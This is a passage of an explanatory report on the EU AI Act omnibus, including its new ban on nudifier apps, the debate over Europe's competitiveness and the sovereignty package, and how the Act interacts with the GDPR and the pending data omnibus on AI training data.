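The law also bans "nudifier" apps, which use AI to create realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. This ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council introduced it in March 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban to a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. McNamara called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

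The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers apps designed to make such images, and also general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them, if the company selling the generator hasn't built in reasonable safeguards. Someone who uses an AI system breaks the ban only if they intend to make this material. Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) concludes that providers of general image and video tools must actively assess how people might misuse those tools.

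Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to start marking AI-generated content, and that extension ended on the same day.

### McNamara on what holds Europe back

In June 2026, after the deal was reached but before it was adopted, McNamara opened the IAPP's Dublin conference. He described the behind-the-scenes pressure on the EU institutions during the negotiations and asked, "Who honestly believes regulation is what is truly holding back AI in Europe?" Bracy reported that McNamara named "compute, capital and energy" as Europe's real problems.

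McNamara said Europe has roughly 5% of the world's computing capacity, though he gives no source for the figure in the remarks Bracy quotes. He said Europe's venture capital is fragmented and far smaller than elsewhere, so start-ups move abroad. Europe also lacks the energy infrastructure to power the data centres that the most advanced models need, he said, and he argued that no amount of deregulation would fix this.

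The timing of the Act supports part of the argument. When McNamara spoke, the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so they can't be the main reason why Europe has few data centres and little venture capital. The GDPR is harder to rule out as a cause, because companies have had to follow it since 2018. CIO Dive reports that the Commission expected the simplification measures to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, a small sum for an economy of the EU's size. But that estimate leaves out the effect of products that companies delay or never launch in Europe.

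By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act does overregulate and is too demanding of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes in the omnibus are "more cosmetic than real", and the EU has only given itself more time. The final law partly supports her view, since a recruitment company will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

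McNamara and Raposo may both be right, because they are mostly talking about different companies. Computing power and capital are decisive for a company that wants to train a leading model. A small company that builds a hiring tool on a rented model needs much less of either, and the cost of complying with the Act could matter more to it.

### Bracy on the move to sovereignty

Hours after the speech, the Commission published a European Technological Sovereignty Package, meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Its proposed Chips Act 2.0 would support European production of advanced semiconductors. The Cloud and AI Development Act would aim to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and create a single EU method for assessing whether cloud and AI services are sovereign. The package also includes a strategy for open-source software and a plan for connecting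 data centres to the energy system. These measures fairly directly address two of McNamara's three problems, compute and energy.

Bracy concluded from the package and the Dublin speeches that the EU was moving beyond regulation. Casovan (2026), who was also in Dublin, agreed. In *The key AI governance issues tackled at AIGG Europe 2026*, she wrote that policymakers' attention had "fully pivoted" to sovereignty. But she added that the people who have to apply the AI Act were still very focused on its details, and that many thought December 2027 left them little time.

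Bracy is right about the political agenda, but regulation has continued. The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but kept most of them, added a new ban and gave the AI Office power to inspect companies. Two months after the Dublin conference, the office began enforcing the GPAI rules. The Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, by contrast, were still proposals that Parliament and the Council had yet to negotiate when Bracy wrote.

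## Where the AI Act meets data protection law

The AI omnibus is now law, but the data omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. Some of its most disputed provisions concern AI, because companies that build or use AI often have to follow both the AI Act and the GDPR.

### Why both laws can apply

The AI Act is a kind of product-safety law, while the GDPR regulates any use of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. Personal data means information about a person who is or could be identified. In an IAPP infographic on the overlap between the two laws, Fazlioglu points out that the GDPR directly protects fundamental rights.

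A system's treatment under one law is a poor guide to its treatment under the other. A spam filter has almost no duties under the AI Act, but it processes people's emails, so the GDPR applies. Software that controls the pressure in a gas network can be high-risk under the AI Act without using any personal data.

When the AI Act and the GDPR both apply, a company has to follow both, and complying with the Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two of the Act's other articles. Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias, and the other covers personal data in supervised test environments.

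### Training a language model on web pages

A company that collects billions of web pages to train a language model also collects personal data, because some of those pages are news reports, forum posts and personal blogs.

Under the AI Act, the company has the duties of a GPAI provider, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training content. The AI Office enforces these duties, which apply whether or not the pages mention anyone.

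Under the GDPR, the company has duties from the moment it collects the pages. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explain them in detail. The company first needs a legal basis. Private companies that scrape the web for AI training often rely on legitimate interests, which has three conditions:

1. The company, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the processing.
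2. The company needs to process the personal data for that purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that interest.

The third condition is the balancing test. A company can improve its chances of passing by excluding some sources, removing personal data early, making it easy for people to use their rights, and reducing the risk that the model memorises and repeats its training data.

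The company must also tell people that it is using their data, although it may not have to contact each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It should collect only what it needs and leave out websites that clearly oppose scraping. According to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), a site can signal this with a robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit, or with a CAPTCHA test. The code of practice has similar rules about paywalls and other technical barriers, so one well-designed crawler could help the company comply with both laws.

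Special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, is harder to deal with because the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and the company needs that exception as well as a legal basis. A large collection of web pages almost certainly contains some. The EDPB thinks the EU Court of Justice's earlier ruling in *GC & Others* may help a company that collects such data only incidentally and takes measures to keep it out, but it wants each case assessed separately. The EDPB's guidelines are still a consultation version, and comments closed on 30 October 2026.

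National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the EDPB coordinates them. The AI Office could accept a company's summary of its training data while one of these authorities finds that the company had no legal basis for collecting the data.

### The GDPR half of Bracy's report

In his IAPP report of 19 November 2025, Bracy relied mainly on Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, to explain the GDPR changes. McGrath called them targeted amendments and "not a reopening of the GDPR", and said they reflected court judgments and EDPB opinions. The Commission wanted to state in the GDPR that organisations may rely on legitimate interests for AI if they comply with all the regulation's existing safeguards. Bracy also covered simpler cookie choices and a single portal for reporting data breaches.

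McGrath's description fits the AI provision fairly well. Fazlioglu and Jones point out in *EU Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB had accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests could be a basis for training and using AI models. Under the proposal, companies would still have to pass the balancing test and let people object. They would also still need consent where another law requires it, as the Digital Markets Act does for some data uses by the largest platforms.

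The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, a change Bracy's report doesn't mention. Information would not be personal for a company without means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the individual. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to an AI developer that has no realistic way of identifying them. The records would remain personal data for the hospital, but could fall outside the GDPR for the developer. The Commission presented this as a reflection of court rulings, but the change is hard to describe as minor because the definition determines what the whole law covers.

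Max Schrems, founder of the privacy campaign group noyb, told the IAPP's readers that the proposal "massively lowers protections for Europeans". He called it "a gift to U.S. Big Tech" and the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years. Bracy quotes these remarks without the legal argument behind them. They seem exaggerated as an objection to the legitimate interests provision in the Commission's version, which kept the balancing test. They are more persuasive against the narrower definition, which would have taken some data out of the GDPR's scope.

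### The dropped change and the Talus interview

Bracy noted that the Commission had dropped a controversial provision from an earlier draft, leaked on 6 November. In an analysis for the IAPP, Boardman (2025), a lawyer at Bird & Bird, explained that the draft would have given extra protection only to data that "directly revealed" something sensitive, such as a person's health or political opinions. The Court of Justice's *Lindenapotheke* ruling also protects data from which someone could infer these things. Under the leaked draft, an order for diabetes medicine, which strongly suggests a diagnosis but doesn't state one, could have lost its extra protection.

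Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, told Bracy that changing the special category rules would be "concerning" and might go too far. Only the leaked text was public at the time. The page for Bracy's *EU enforcement and guidance* describes a wide-ranging conversation about the EDPB's priorities and work, but his news report quotes Talus only on special category data.

This concern was out of date by the time The Privacy Advisor Podcast released the episode on 20 November. Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Talus said that day she was "quite relieved" that the Commission had dropped the change. Bracy had already made clear in his news report that the provision was gone, so anyone who also read it would not have been misled by the episode.

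But the Commission had kept a different change to the special category rules, one that Bracy's report leaves out. It proposed an exception for AI developers that end up with such data unintentionally. They would have to try to keep it out and remove any they found. In the leaked version Boardman described, a developer could instead stop the data from appearing in the system's output if removing it would take disproportionate effort.

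In *Podcast with Eric Seufert on the EU’s GDPR/AI reform package*, the law professor Barczentewicz explains why developers want this exception. On a strict reading of the GDPR, including sensitive data even by accident would probably require explicit consent from each person. No company could obtain that for billions of web pages, so large language models would be unlawful. Barczentewicz doesn't think this is the best reading, but says some data protection authorities support it. The EDPB's view of *GC & Others* offers a way around the problem, but it is less certain than a written exception.

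### Using sensitive data to detect bias

A company usually needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants to find out whether its recruitment software rejects people from an ethnic minority more often than others. Ethnicity is special category data, which the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use for this purpose under strict conditions. The AI omnibus proposal extended the permission to providers and deployers (organisations that use a system) of any AI system or model.

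The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, responded in a joint opinion in January 2026. They supported simplification in general but wanted to limit this permission to cases where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm, according to the EDPB's summary. They also wanted to keep the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review.

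They also objected to other parts of the AI omnibus. They thought that ending the registration of systems that companies judge not to be high-risk would encourage companies to claim the exemption without justification. They wanted companies to remain responsible for AI literacy and asked legislators to keep delays to a minimum. Talus said data protection authorities "must maintain a central role" in supervising the use of personal data.

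The Council restored the strict necessity standard in its March 2026 negotiating position, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The final law includes that standard and keeps the extension to other systems. Its preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

The new Article 4a, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the conditions. The recruitment company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must then secure the sensitive data, limit who can see it and keep it from other parties, which seems to rule out simply handing it to an outside auditor. It must delete the data when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed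 the data.

For companies that gained the permission through the omnibus, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This is narrower than the Commission's proposal, but it doesn't include the seriousness test the regulators wanted. Roccia reported that Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, said at the IAPP's Dublin conference in June that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

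### The data omnibus since February 2026

The two regulators adopted a second joint opinion, on the data omnibus, on 10 February 2026. They opposed the new definition of personal data. According to the presentation *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they saw no need to write legitimate interests for AI training into the GDPR, but wanted more transparency and clear rules on the balancing test and the right to object if legislators did so anyway. They also asked for a clearer limit on the exception for leftover sensitive data. They supported several less disputed changes, including a longer deadline for reporting data breaches and common templates for data protection impact assessments.

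At first, the member states went further than the regulators. A Council compromise dated 15 April rejected the legitimate interests article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The next text, dated 21 May, left out that article, the new definition and the main cookie reform, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

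Ireland took over the Council presidency from Cyprus in July, and on 21 October the member states agreed on a position that brought the article back, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The article, now numbered 88 bis, would allow companies to develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). White reported for the IAPP, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data. The Council also wants safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training.

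Schrems called the Council's text "digital expropriation". noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” for AI companies* (2026) argues that companies could now assume that their interests outweigh people's rights. The Council added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties under the GDPR, but noyb says these would apply anyway, so the references add no protection.

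The article's effect would depend largely on how courts read it. If it only confirms that legitimate interests can be a basis for AI, a company would still have to pass the balancing test, much as it would under the EDPB's guidelines. If courts took it to mean that AI companies normally pass the test, people would have to rely much more on objecting after a company had collected their data. Noyb's claim of "virtually no restrictions" assumes the second reading.

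The group also says that Germany supported the text. But *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position as a whole. Among other things, Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes first.

The Council's position is not law. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the trilogue can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reports that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). For now, a company training a model has to comply with the current GDPR.

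### Joint guidelines on the two laws

In December 2024 the EDPB called for more clarity on how the GDPR fits with the AI Act, and it is now writing joint guidelines with the Commission. The guidelines have taken longer than expected. In November 2025 the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, thought they would be ready by early 2026 (Andrews, 2025, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026 an EU official said that work on them would not wait for the omnibus negotiations to finish and that a draft would follow in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In June, Roccia expected a draft soon and thought the final version could come by the end of the year. No draft was known to be public by early December 2026.

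Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said in Dublin that the planned guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could let organisations combine the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and the GDPR's data protection impact assessment in one document. A bank that uses AI to judge whether customers can repay a loan will probably need both. A shopping centre that films large numbers of visitors without using AI may need only the data protection assessment.

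Publishing before the data omnibus is settled would help companies sooner, but the EDPB and the Commission might have to revise the sections on training data and legitimate interests once the GDPR changes.
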